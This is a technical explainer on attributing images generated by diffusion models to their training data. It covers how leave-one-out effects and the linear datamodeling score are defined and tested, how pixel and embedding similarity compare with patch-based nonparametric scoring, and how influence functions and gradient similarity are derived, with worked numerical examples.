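# Influence functions, gradient projections and similarity scores for tracing generated images to training data

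## What it means for a training image to matter, and how a ranking is tested

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine learning model's behaviour back to its training data. For image generators, the question comes up in copyright disputes, in proposals to pay the artists whose pictures were used for training, and when engineers want to find bad data. An attribution method gives every training image, or every contributor (a person or source that supplied a set of images), an attribution score meant to measure how much it mattered. Some methods measure how alike two images are, in their pixels or in another model's internal representation. Others, such as influence functions and TRAK, use gradients, which describe the direction in which each training image pushes the model's parameters. The resulting rankings often disagree, and choosing between them requires a definition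 of "mattered" and an experiment that can prove a ranking wrong.

### How a diffusion model learns

The generators in question are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A training step takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$ (often 1,000), and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is almost the clean picture and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over noise levels and noise draws:

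$$L(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the whole training set. To generate a new image, the computer starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time. For example, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*.

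Attribution research relies on two features of this procedure. Researchers can start two different models from the same noise and compare the images they generate. They can also compute the denoising loss for any image, including a generated one, to measure how well the model accounts for it.

Retraining a large text-to-image model from scratch dozens of times is too expensive for almost anyone, so researchers fine-tune one instead, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, is much smaller than the dimensions of $W$. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, on paintings with rank 128, training 25.5 million parameters. The "training set" in such an experiment is only the fine-tuning set, so deleting a painter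 from it doesn't remove anything the base model had already learned about that painter.

### The counterfactual question

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, put the question in a form that much later work has adopted: what would happen if one trained the model on some given part of the training set? An image matters to the extent that the model would have come out differently without it. Write $D$ for the training set, $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $f$ for the output function, the quantity one cares about. The leave-one-out effect of image $i$ is then

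$$f(\theta(D)) - f(\theta(D \setminus \{i\}))$$

A positive value means the output was higher with the image than without it. If $f$ is the denoising loss on some picture, a helpful training image has a negative effect, because it lowered the loss.

A training image can closely resemble a generated image without having much influence on it. Two nearly identical photographs of a horse may look equally like a generated horse, yet deleting one of them may change almost nothing as long as the other stays. Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity does not fully capture influence. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) repeat the warning for diffusion models in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, and add that debugging a model or curating its data requires scores that predict the effects of changing the training data.

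Measuring the leave-one-out effect directly is rarely practical for single images, because it requires one retraining per image. Training is also random, since the initial weights and the order of the data change from run to run, and removing one image in 5,000 will probably change the output less than a new random seed does. Zheng and colleagues excluded exact leave-one-out from their comparison as intractable. It becomes feasible when one removes contributors instead of single images and there are only a few dozen or a few hundred contributors.

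Papers that share this definition can still estimate different quantities, because they differ in what $f$ measures and what they remove from the training set.

Zheng and colleagues score individual training images for a single query image, the generated image being traced. Their output function is the denoising loss on the query image. This measures how well a retrained model would denoise the image, which is not quite the same as whether it would still produce it.

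Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, study three whole-model properties, each a single number computed over many generated images: the Inception Score of 10,240 images (high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images spread over many classes), the spread of 1,024 generated faces over 20 demographic clusters, and the 90th percentile of a predicted aesthetic rating among 50 generated paintings. The contributors were labellers, celebrities and artists, respectively. A painter can be the main source of one generated picture but contribute nothing to such a number.

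*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) returns to the single query image but removes a whole object class or art style at once from the training data. It measures how much worse the model without that group fits the image, using a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood that is closely related to the denoising loss. The effect of removing a group need not equal the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects, because images in the same style can substitute for one another. A method that does well on one of these targets may do badly on another, so readers need to know which target an experiment used to interpret a claim that a method works.

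### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test, which builds on earlier work by Ilyas and others. If attribution scores measure how much each image matters, they should predict what happens when large random parts of the training set are removed.

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, each keeping the same fraction $\alpha$ of it.
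2. Train a new model on each subset and measure the output $f$. Do this with $R$ different random seeds per subset and average the results.
3. For each subset $S$, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of its members: $g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$. This sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by measured output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
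5. If the target is a query image, repeat for many query images and take the average. A whole-model property gives just one correlation.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly all the computation is in the second step, which requires $M \times R$ trainings. Zheng and colleagues trained 192 models for each dataset, using three seeds for each of 64 subsets containing half the data. The same models can then be used to evaluate any number of attribution methods. The settings have changed little since. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also uses 64 half-sized subsets for diffusion models, with 500 generated images as queries. Papers usually report the LDS as a percentage.

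For example, four contributors a, b, c and d have scores 5, 3, 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every subset is a pair. Suppose somebody trains a model on each of the six pairs.

| Pair kept | Summed score | Predicted rank | Measured property | Measured rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| ac | 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| ad | 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| bc | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
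| bd | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 |
| cd | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Without ties, the Spearman correlation of $n$ items is 1 minus six times that sum divided by $n(n^2-1)$, which here gives $1 - 24/210 = 0.886$.

The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Scores of 50, 30, 20 and 10 would get the same 0.886, and so would 1, −1, −2 and −3. This second set is the original scores minus 4, which lowers every sum by 8 because each pair has two members, yet it makes three of the four contributors look harmful. The LDS therefore cannot be used to tell whether a contributor helps or hurts in absolute terms, or how big a payment should be. Georgiev and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well scores predict the exact magnitude of a change, but a rank correlation cannot measure that.

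No scores could have reached 1 in this example. Putting ab above ad requires b to score higher than d, and putting ad above ac requires d to score higher than c. But cd came out above bd, which requires c to score higher than b, so the three requirements contradict each other. The best that any four scores can do with these measurements is 0.886. The limit is below 1 because step 3 adds the scores. Park and colleagues chose addition because the great majority of attribution methods are additive, some by axiom and others, like influence functions, because they rest on a first-order approximation. *Daunce* (2025), another attribution paper, states this assumption explicitly. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are poor or that the effects do not add, and we cannot tell which from the LDS alone.

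### Subset size, random seeds and negative scores

The fraction $\alpha$ of the training data kept in each subset determines which counterfactual is tested. At 0.5, the models are retrained without half of their data, which is very different from removing one painting. Values near 1 are closer to the leave-one-out question, but the subsets are then nearly identical, so their outputs differ little and there is little to rank. If the effects of training images were additive, the variance of the output between subsets would be proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at 0.5, so the usual choice of 0.5 is at least sensible for getting a measurable signal. Small values test how much a contributor matters when the model has little other data to learn from.

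Lin and colleagues measured leave-one-out effects by retraining for 20 contributors, each representing one class of small photographs. The LDS of these effects varied with $\alpha$. It was 17.0% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 30.7% at 0.5 and 13.6% at 0.75, with 95% confidence intervals of five or six points either way. Even measured leave-one-out effects therefore predicted the effect of removing many contributors together rather poorly, though noise in the retraining may partly explain this.

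Random seeds put a ceiling on the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how high it is. The measured output of a retrained model is the average output for that subset plus noise from the seed. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of that noise divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. With $R$ seeds per subset, the correlation one observes is

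$$\text{observed} = \frac{\text{true}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The formula holds exactly for Pearson correlation, and approximately for Spearman when the data are close to Gaussian. For a small image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs, Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ = 3.43. Changing the seed changed the output more than swapping out half the training set. At that noise level, perfect scores would reach a correlation of about 0.48 with one seed per subset, 0.68 with three and 0.77 with five. Two fine-tuned language models were much less noisy, with $\lambda$ at 0.19 and 0.39.

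Vary and colleagues did not test diffusion models, so the ceiling for image generators is unknown. The results for fine-tuned language models give some reason to expect that LoRA experiments are less noisy than training from scratch, but that is a guess. The ceiling is the same for every method tested on the same retrained models, so methods can still be compared within one experiment. Comparing LDS values across datasets is much riskier, but with two or more seeds per subset one can estimate $\lambda$ and divide out its effect.

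The number of subsets matters too. A whole-model property gives a single correlation, which can vary a lot by chance. With $M$ subsets, scores that contain no information give correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, or about 0.13 for 64 subsets and 0.10 for 100. An LDS averaged over many query images varies far less. With 64 subsets and 1,000 generated images, Zheng and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. But averaging does not remove bias, and a Spearman correlation computed from few subsets tends to be slightly too close to zero. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, Vary and colleagues found that most of the error came from this bias rather than from scatter. After they corrected for it, as few as 4 subsets reproduced the score from 300 with a typical error of 3.2%. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) found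 little spread on two small classifiers, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero. Many whole-model scores for diffusion models are also close to zero.

A negative LDS means that the ranking runs backwards, so subsets with higher predictions tended to have lower outputs. A value of −3% for a whole-model property is most likely chance, but a large negative value is less likely to be. Lin and colleagues tried to predict how 50 celebrities contribute to the diversity of generated faces from the average CLIP similarity between each celebrity's images and the model's output. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and the similarity is the cosine between its embeddings of two images. With half the celebrities kept, the LDS was −32.2%, with an interval of less than one point either way. A plausible reason is that faces close to the typical output belong to the majority clusters,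 and more majority faces make the output less diverse. Flipping the sign and reporting +32.2% would be valid only if one had decided to do so before looking at the results.

### Removal tests and top-1 agreement

In a removal test, which is blunter, researchers delete the top-ranked data, retrain the model, and check whether the output changes more than it would have anyway. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring images from training sets of 5,000. They generated 60 pictures before and after, using the same starting noise for each pair, and compared each pair by pixel distance and CLIP similarity. As a control, they deleted 1,000 random images instead, which was essential because removing any fifth of the data will change the pictures. For whole-model properties, Lin and colleagues removed the top 40% of contributors and reported the relative change in the property.

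*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) defends a test of this type as the only reliable one for diffusion models. The test removes the images that supposedly produced a picture, retrains the model from scratch, and checks whether it can still generate that picture. This avoids adding scores and is close to what an artist would want to know, but calling it the only reliable test goes too far. It checks only the top of the ranking, and it tries only one deletion per ranking, while the LDS tries dozens.

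Every method needs its own retrained models, so to limit computation, Lin and colleagues ran the test only for the method with the best LDS in each category. The 2026 paper saves time by testing several generated pictures in one retraining. This can mean deleting up to 40% of the training data at once, and a picture may then change because of images removed to test another picture. When the test ranks artists, who supply different numbers of paintings, removing the top 40% can delete more images under one ranking than under another, which may explain some of the difference between methods.

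When there are few groups of training images, researchers can retrain the model without each group in turn to get a true ranking for comparison. Murata and colleagues did this for 10 object classes and for 16 art styles. Their main measure is top-1 agreement, the share of query images for which a method and the retraining rank the same group first. Random guessing would score 10% for the classes and about 6% for the styles.

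They prefer it to rank correlation because a rank correlation gives every position equal weight. In the example above, confusing ac with ad near the top lowered the correlation exactly as much as confusing bd with cd at the bottom, although anyone dividing up credit would care more about the top. In their art-style experiment, one method, adapted from earlier work by Wang and others, ranked the right style first for 4.7% of the images, no better than guessing, while CLIP similarity did so for 33.8%. Yet the first method had the higher Spearman correlation over the 16 styles, 0.147 to 0.117, which can only be due to the order of styles further down the list.

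Top-1 agreement has the opposite weakness. It ignores everything after first place, and it treats confusing two almost equally important styles the same as a large error. The true ranking also depends partly on the choice of output function. For the 10 object classes, Murata and colleagues replaced their likelihood bound with a closely related function, a direct estimate of the likelihood, using the same retrained models. The two versions agreed on the most important class for 68.3% of the images.

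## Similarity of pixels and embeddings as a stand-in for influence

The simplest attribution scores measure how closely each training image resembles the query image. They require the images and, at most, a publicly available network to compute their embeddings. They don't use the generator's parameters, so anyone who has the training images can compute them, even when a company keeps the generator secret. For the same reason, a given query image gets the same ranking of training images regardless of the generator's architecture or how well it was trained.

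### Pixels, CLIP and DINO

Pixel similarity treats an image as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. For a query image $x$ and a training image $z$, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(x,z) = \frac{x \cdot z}{\|x\|\,\|z\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two images' pixels stays the same if one image's brightness is halved, provided black is 0, but it can change greatly if the image's content shifts position. For example, a row of four pixels alternating between white and black is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the same stripes shifted by one pixel are (0, 1, 0, 1). The cosine between these two rows is 0, while a plain grey row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Pixel similarity therefore ranks the grey row above the shifted copy. It finds near-exact copies and images with the same broad layout of light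 and dark, but it can miss the same subject in another part of the frame.

Embedding similarity uses the same formula but replaces the pixels with the output of a network trained for some other purpose. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) compares several such networks. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, so its embeddings mostly reflect what a caption would mention, such as the subject, the setting and often the style. Two photographs of different horses in different poses get a high CLIP similarity although hardly any pixels match. Details that captions leave out, such as the exact texture of a brushstroke, probably count for less. DINO was trained on images alone to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture, and its embeddings keep more of the visual structure. In the retraining tests of *Data Attribution for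 Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), DINO similarity did better than pixel or caption similarity.

These scores compare one image with another, so ranking contributors requires combining the scores for each contributor's images. Murata and colleagues average the CLIP similarity between the query image and all the images in a class or style. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, try both the average and the maximum over a contributor's images. When the target is a property of the whole model, they first average over many generated images. The average doesn't account for how many images a contributor supplied, and the maximum can depend on a single image.

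An embedding can also be trained for attribution. Wang and colleagues started from a slow method that makes the generator forget the query image and then checks which training images it denoises worse. They trained a small network on top of DINO embeddings of the images and CLIP embeddings of the captions, so that cosine similarity would reproduce the slow method's ranking. Looking up a new query image is then as quick as any similarity search. But the embedding has learned from one generator's parameters, so unlike plain CLIP or DINO similarity, it depends on that model.

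### GMValuator

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GMValuator*, turn similarity into a division of credit over a whole collection of generated images. For each generated image $j$, they first use CLIP embeddings to find a set $P_j$ of its $k$ nearest training images. They then measure the distance $d_{ij}$ to each of these more carefully with LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of an image network, or with DreamSim, which is closer to human judgements of similarity. The credit that training image $i$ gets from generated image $j$ is

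$$V_{ij} = q_j\,\frac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\sum_{l \in P_j}\exp(-d_{lj})} \quad \text{if } i \in P_j, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The total value of training image $i$ is the sum of $V_{ij}$ over all generated images. The weight $q_j$ is a quality rating for generated image $j$, between 0 and 1, computed by another network, MANIQA.

Suppose a generated image has quality 0.9 and three neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neighbours get credits of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24, which add up to 0.9. The last is three times as far away as the first but still gets two thirds as much credit. LPIPS distances mostly lie between 0 and 1, and over that range the weight $\exp(-d)$ varies by a factor of less than three. With $k = 50$, the setting Lu and colleagues use, a training image's score is therefore close to the number of generated images that have it among their 50 nearest neighbours.

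Yang and colleagues set the credit outside the nearest neighbours to zero because tiny contributions from thousands of irrelevant images would otherwise add up. They added the quality weight because GMValuator would otherwise distribute a full unit of credit for a garbled image among training images that look nothing like it. The weight solves only part of the problem, since GMValuator still distributes almost a full unit for a sharp, attractive image that resembles nothing in the training set. Credits are never negative, so GMValuator also cannot identify a training image that made the output worse.

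To test the method, Yang and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the generated image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, 77% of the top 30 images did when the distance was measured with DreamSim, compared with 50% for LPIPS and 42% for Euclidean distance. On generated faces, the top five matched the gender of the face 99% of the time with DreamSim and 64% with Euclidean distance, which is not far above guessing. The choice of distance therefore matters a lot for finding similar pictures, but the tests don't establish whether those pictures influenced the generator, because nobody removed them and retrained it.

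### Where resemblance and influence separate

Suppose a training set contains twenty near-identical photographs of one lighthouse, and the query image shows that lighthouse. All twenty have a similarity close to 1 and fill the top of the ranking, yet each leave-one-out effect is close to zero, as with the two horse photographs in the earlier example. The duplicates would also lower the LDS of the similarity scores. A random half of the training set omits all twenty only about once in a million draws. The number included varies between subsets, and so do the summed scores, but the model's output barely changes. Deleting all twenty together might change the output a great deal, and in that case the high similarity would be a better guide than the twenty leave-one-out effects. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the training set contains no duplicates.

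An image can resemble a model's output without having influenced it. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained separate diffusion models on non-overlapping subsets of a dataset. Starting from the same noise, the models often generated nearly identical pictures. A picture from the first model can therefore look as much like the second model's training images as like the first's, even though the second model's training images had no effect on the first model.

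There is good reason to expect influence without resemblance, although it is harder to demonstrate for a single image. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) describes a training method that improves image generators with low-quality, synthetic and out-of-distribution pictures. Blurred street scenes might, for example, help a generator of animal pictures learn how large areas of light and colour usually fit together. Those scenes would get low similarity scores for every generated animal, even if they had been useful. In one test of GMValuator, Yang and colleagues assumed instead that noisy images contribute little. They added 100 noisy digits to a set of handwritten digits and counted it as a success that GMValuator ranked them low. But if the generator produces clean digits, a similarity score will rank noisy ones low almost automatically, whether or not they affected the generator.

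Park and colleagues used TRAK to trace how a CLIP model had learned to associate certain images with their captions. For one image, the most similar training example by CLIP similarity showed a polar bear. Its TRAK score was negative, which suggests that training on it made the model worse at matching the image to its caption. Retraining the model would provide stronger evidence, because TRAK's score is an estimate. The evidence is also indirect because CLIP is not an image generator.

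Still, the most influential images may usually be among the similar ones. Wang and colleagues ranked the roughly 118,000 training images of a text-to-image model with their slow unlearning method. They made a second ranking limited to the query image's nearest neighbours in an off-the-shelf embedding space. Then they deleted the top images from each ranking and retrained the model. Deleting 500 or 1,000 images raised the denoising loss on the query image equally under both rankings. When they deleted 4,000, the loss rose by 0.0110 with the full ranking and 0.0097 with the restricted one, compared with 0.0035 for random deletions. Similarity was enough to narrow down the candidates in this experiment, although some influence came from images outside the nearest neighbours.

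### The ideal denoiser

The best argument for similarity comes from the mathematics of denoising. Predicting the noise in an image is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since the noisy image is a known mixture of the two. To keep the formula simple, let the noisy image be $y = z + \sigma\epsilon$, a training image plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, without the shrinking factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. If the training set contains the images $z_1, \dots, z_N$, any of them could have produced $y$, and those closer to $y$ are more likely to have done so. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the training images, weighted by these probabilities:

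$$D(y) = \sum_n w_n z_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y - z_n\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big(-\|y - z_m\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}$$

This function exactly minimises the denoising loss on a finite training set. If two training images are at squared distances 2 and 6 from $y$ and the variance is 1, their unnormalised weights are $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-3} = 0.050$. Dividing by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12. At the same distances, a variance of 4 gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and a variance of 0.25 gives the closer image a weight of more than 0.999.

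For an ideal denoiser, a training image's contribution to each prediction depends only on how close the image is, and computing it doesn't require the model's parameters. GMValuator's formula has the same form: it divides the exponential of the negative distance by a sum. However, it uses a perceptual distance and has no noise level.

The weight $w_n$ is still not a leave-one-out effect. Removing image $n$ and renormalising the other weights changes the prediction by

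$$D(y) - D_{-n}(y) = \frac{w_n}{1-w_n}\,\big(z_n - D(y)\big)$$

Deleting an image has a large effect when the image has a large weight and differs from the average of the set. In the example with weights 0.88 and 0.12, deleting the closer image moves the prediction by 88% of the distance between the two images. If an exact duplicate of the closer image is added, each copy has a weight of 0.47, but deleting one moves the prediction by only 6% of that distance. The lighthouse problem therefore remains even in the setting most favourable to similarity.

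A more basic objection is that an ideal denoiser cannot create anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. As generation proceeds, the noisy image drifts slightly towards one training image. This raises that training image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it, until it has all the weight and the process ends with a copy of it. Real diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, but most of what they generate is new, so they have not learned the ideal denoiser. An argument based on the weights the ideal denoiser gives to training images may therefore not apply to them.

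### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli suggest that two restrictions explain how networks depart from the ideal denoiser. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, computes each pixel mainly from a small neighbourhood around it, and it has limited information about where in the picture that neighbourhood is. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. This denoiser is again a weighted average with the same exponential weights, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and each pixel has its own weights. One corner of the generated picture can therefore follow a patch from one training image while the opposite corner follows a patch from another.

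Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one entirely black and one entirely white. The ideal denoiser can generate only these two. A denoiser that works with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can generate a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

This theory predicts individual outputs of small convolutional models well. Given the same starting noise, the median $r^2$ between the predicted and the generated picture was at least 0.9 for the best architecture on each of four simple datasets. The theory also reproduces errors such as trousers with three legs, which occur because distant parts of the image develop independently late in the process. The fit is looser for a model with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image and are standard in larger generators. The theory's median $r^2$ for that model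 was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser's predictions of the same images.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also found that averages of patches match trained networks better than the ideal denoiser does, except at high noise levels, and that the best patch size shrinks as the noise falls. Convolution may not be the underlying cause of this locality, since *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that it comes from statistical properties of the training images. If so, the case for patch similarity is stronger because it depends less on the architecture. However, *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) shows that generation passes through a short transition in which any purely local denoiser must fail. Patch similarity may therefore miss anything that is determined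 during that transition from information across the whole image.

### Nonparametric Data Attribution

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use the weights of this patch denoiser as attribution scores. "Nonparametric" means that the method works on the images alone. It goes through these steps:

1. Add noise to the query image at five noise levels, $t$ = 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 out of 1,000.
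2. Around each pixel $\ell$ of the noisy image, cut out a square patch $x_{t,\ell}$ of $P$ by $P$ pixels. Compare it with every patch $u$ of the same size, at every position, in every training image.
3. Turn the squared distances into weights that add up to 1 over all training patches:

$$W_t(u \mid x_{t,\ell}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_{t,\ell} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_v \exp\!\big(-\|x_{t,\ell} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}$$

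4. For each training image, add up the weights of its 100 best-matching patches.
5. Add the results over all pixels of the query image and average over the five noise levels.

The formula in step 3 is the ideal denoiser's formula with the shrinking factor restored and images replaced by patches. Because the comparison covers every position, a shifted copy still scores highly, which it would not with pixel similarity. Unlike a single CLIP similarity score, the method also shows which parts of a training image match which parts of the query image.

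Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation with the patches at half resolution and take a weighted average of the two results. The coarse version compares overall shapes and the fine version compares textures. The patches range from 3 to 21 pixels wide and generally grow with the noise. On a set of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, each 32 by 32 pixels, the best patch width at full resolution was 5 pixels at $t$ = 100, 7 at 200, 9 at 300, and 21 at 400 and 500. A patch of 21 by 21 pixels covers 43% of the picture, so the comparison is hardly local at $t$ = 400 and 500. Above $t$ = 500, there was little useful signal at any patch size.

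The method needs a lot of computation for one that uses no gradients. Each query image in that dataset has 1,024 patches and the training set has about 5 million, so each query image requires roughly 5 billion comparisons per noise level. Zhao and colleagues speed this up by expanding the squared distance into the squared lengths of the two patches and their dot product. Sliding the query patch over a training image as a convolution filter gives all the dot products for that image in one pass. This also avoids storing every patch separately, which would take $P^2$ times as much memory as the dataset.

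The method does not need the generator, but Zhao and colleagues needed retrained models to tune it. They chose the patch size for each noise level by the LDS on held-out photographs, and also used the LDS to choose how to mix the two resolutions, how many patches to keep and where to stop adding noise. They then used the same settings for generated images. Someone investigating a secret commercial model could not repeat this tuning and would have to use settings tuned on another dataset, perhaps one with much smaller images.

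Zhao and colleagues cautiously interpret attribution without access to a model as a principled guess about how the training data might have influenced the image, assuming that some model trained on this data produced it. They also propose a broader reading, in which the method formalises how people recognise the likely sources of a picture without knowing how it was made. This second reading drops the counterfactual question, because a person can recognise a likely source even if the model could have produced the image without it.

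The similarity between models trained on separate data both supports and undermines the method. If different networks turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, the general statistics of the data must largely determine the result, so a method that looks only at data has a chance of predicting it. But if the picture hardly changes when every training image is replaced by others of the same kind, most individual images cannot have mattered much. The version of *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, warns that the scores are estimates of influence, not proof that a model used an image. If an artist added a painting that the generator never saw to the set of candidates, it might rank first.

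## Influence functions and gradient similarity

Unlike similarity scores, influence functions take the generator into account. They estimate how its trained parameters would have changed if one training image had been given less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The method is appealing because it can score every training image from a single trained model, without retraining.

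### From a small change in weight to a score

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $N$ the number of training images. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the denoising loss on training image $i$, $q$ the gradient of the output function $f$, and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss, all evaluated at $\theta^*$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

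1. Give image $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training. The parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$ now minimise $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n L(x_n;\theta) + \varepsilon L(x_i;\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary model, and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ deletes the image.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0$, so the optimum moves by $\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}g_i$.
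3. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -q^\top H^{-1} g_i$.
4. Extend this straight line to $\varepsilon = -1/N$:

$$f(\theta(D\setminus\{i\})) - f(\theta(D)) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The factor $1/N$ is the same for every image, so the attribution score usually omits it, leaving $\tau_i = q^\top H^{-1} g_i$. If $f$ is the denoising loss on the query image, a positive score means that deleting image $i$ would raise that loss, so the image was helpful. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign, so computing an LDS requires reversing the sign of one of them.

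A model with one parameter and the loss $(\theta - x)^2$ shows how accurate the estimate is. Its optimum is the average of the training values, which is 4 for the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The curvature is 2 and the gradient for the value 10 is −12, so the formula predicts that deleting this value moves the optimum by $-12/(2 \cdot 4) = -1.5$. The average of the other three values is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate is too small because the formula still includes the deleted value's share of the curvature. With 5,000 values, the error would be 1/5,000 of the true change.

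### Where diffusion models break the assumptions

The derivation requires a converged model, because otherwise the gradient in step 2 is not zero. But engineers normally stop training after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the loss has settled. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) found that with Zheng and colleagues' training recipe, the loss at some noise levels was still falling after 200 passes over the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used about 800 passes on the same kind of small dataset.

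It also requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction around $\theta^*$. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) assume strict convexity when they derive the formula in *RelatIF*, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. In some directions it is almost flat, so the inverse curvature is very large and small errors in the gradients dominate the score. In others it may curve downwards, and then $\theta^*$ is not a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ and inverts $H + \lambda I$ instead.

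Finally, the change to the training data has to be small. Deleting one image in 50,000 is probably small enough, but computing the LDS involves deleting half of them. The formula also differs from retraining because it follows one optimum as it shifts, while a network retrained from a new random seed can end up with very different parameters.

### Gradient similarity

As the damping $\lambda$ grows, the curvature matters less, and the ranking approaches the one obtained by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product $q^\top g_i$. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, the same measure used for pixels and embeddings. Both the dot product and the cosine are called gradient similarity. If $f$ is the loss on the query image, one step of gradient descent on image $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $f$ by about $\eta\,q^\top g_i$. TracInCP adds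 up such dot products over several checkpoints saved during training.

The curvature matrix can reverse the ranking given by gradient similarity. Suppose a model has two parameters, the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Image A has gradient (3, 1) and image B has gradient (0, 2). The dot products are 4 for A and 2 for B, and the cosines are 0.89 and 0.71, so gradient similarity ranks A first. The influence function divides each component by its curvature before taking the dot product. A then scores $3/10 + 1 = 1.3$ and B scores 2, so B ranks first.

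High curvature means that the training set as a whole strongly constrains the first parameter. Image A's gradient is largest for that parameter but has little effect on it, while image B's gradient acts on the second parameter, which the other images constrain only weakly.

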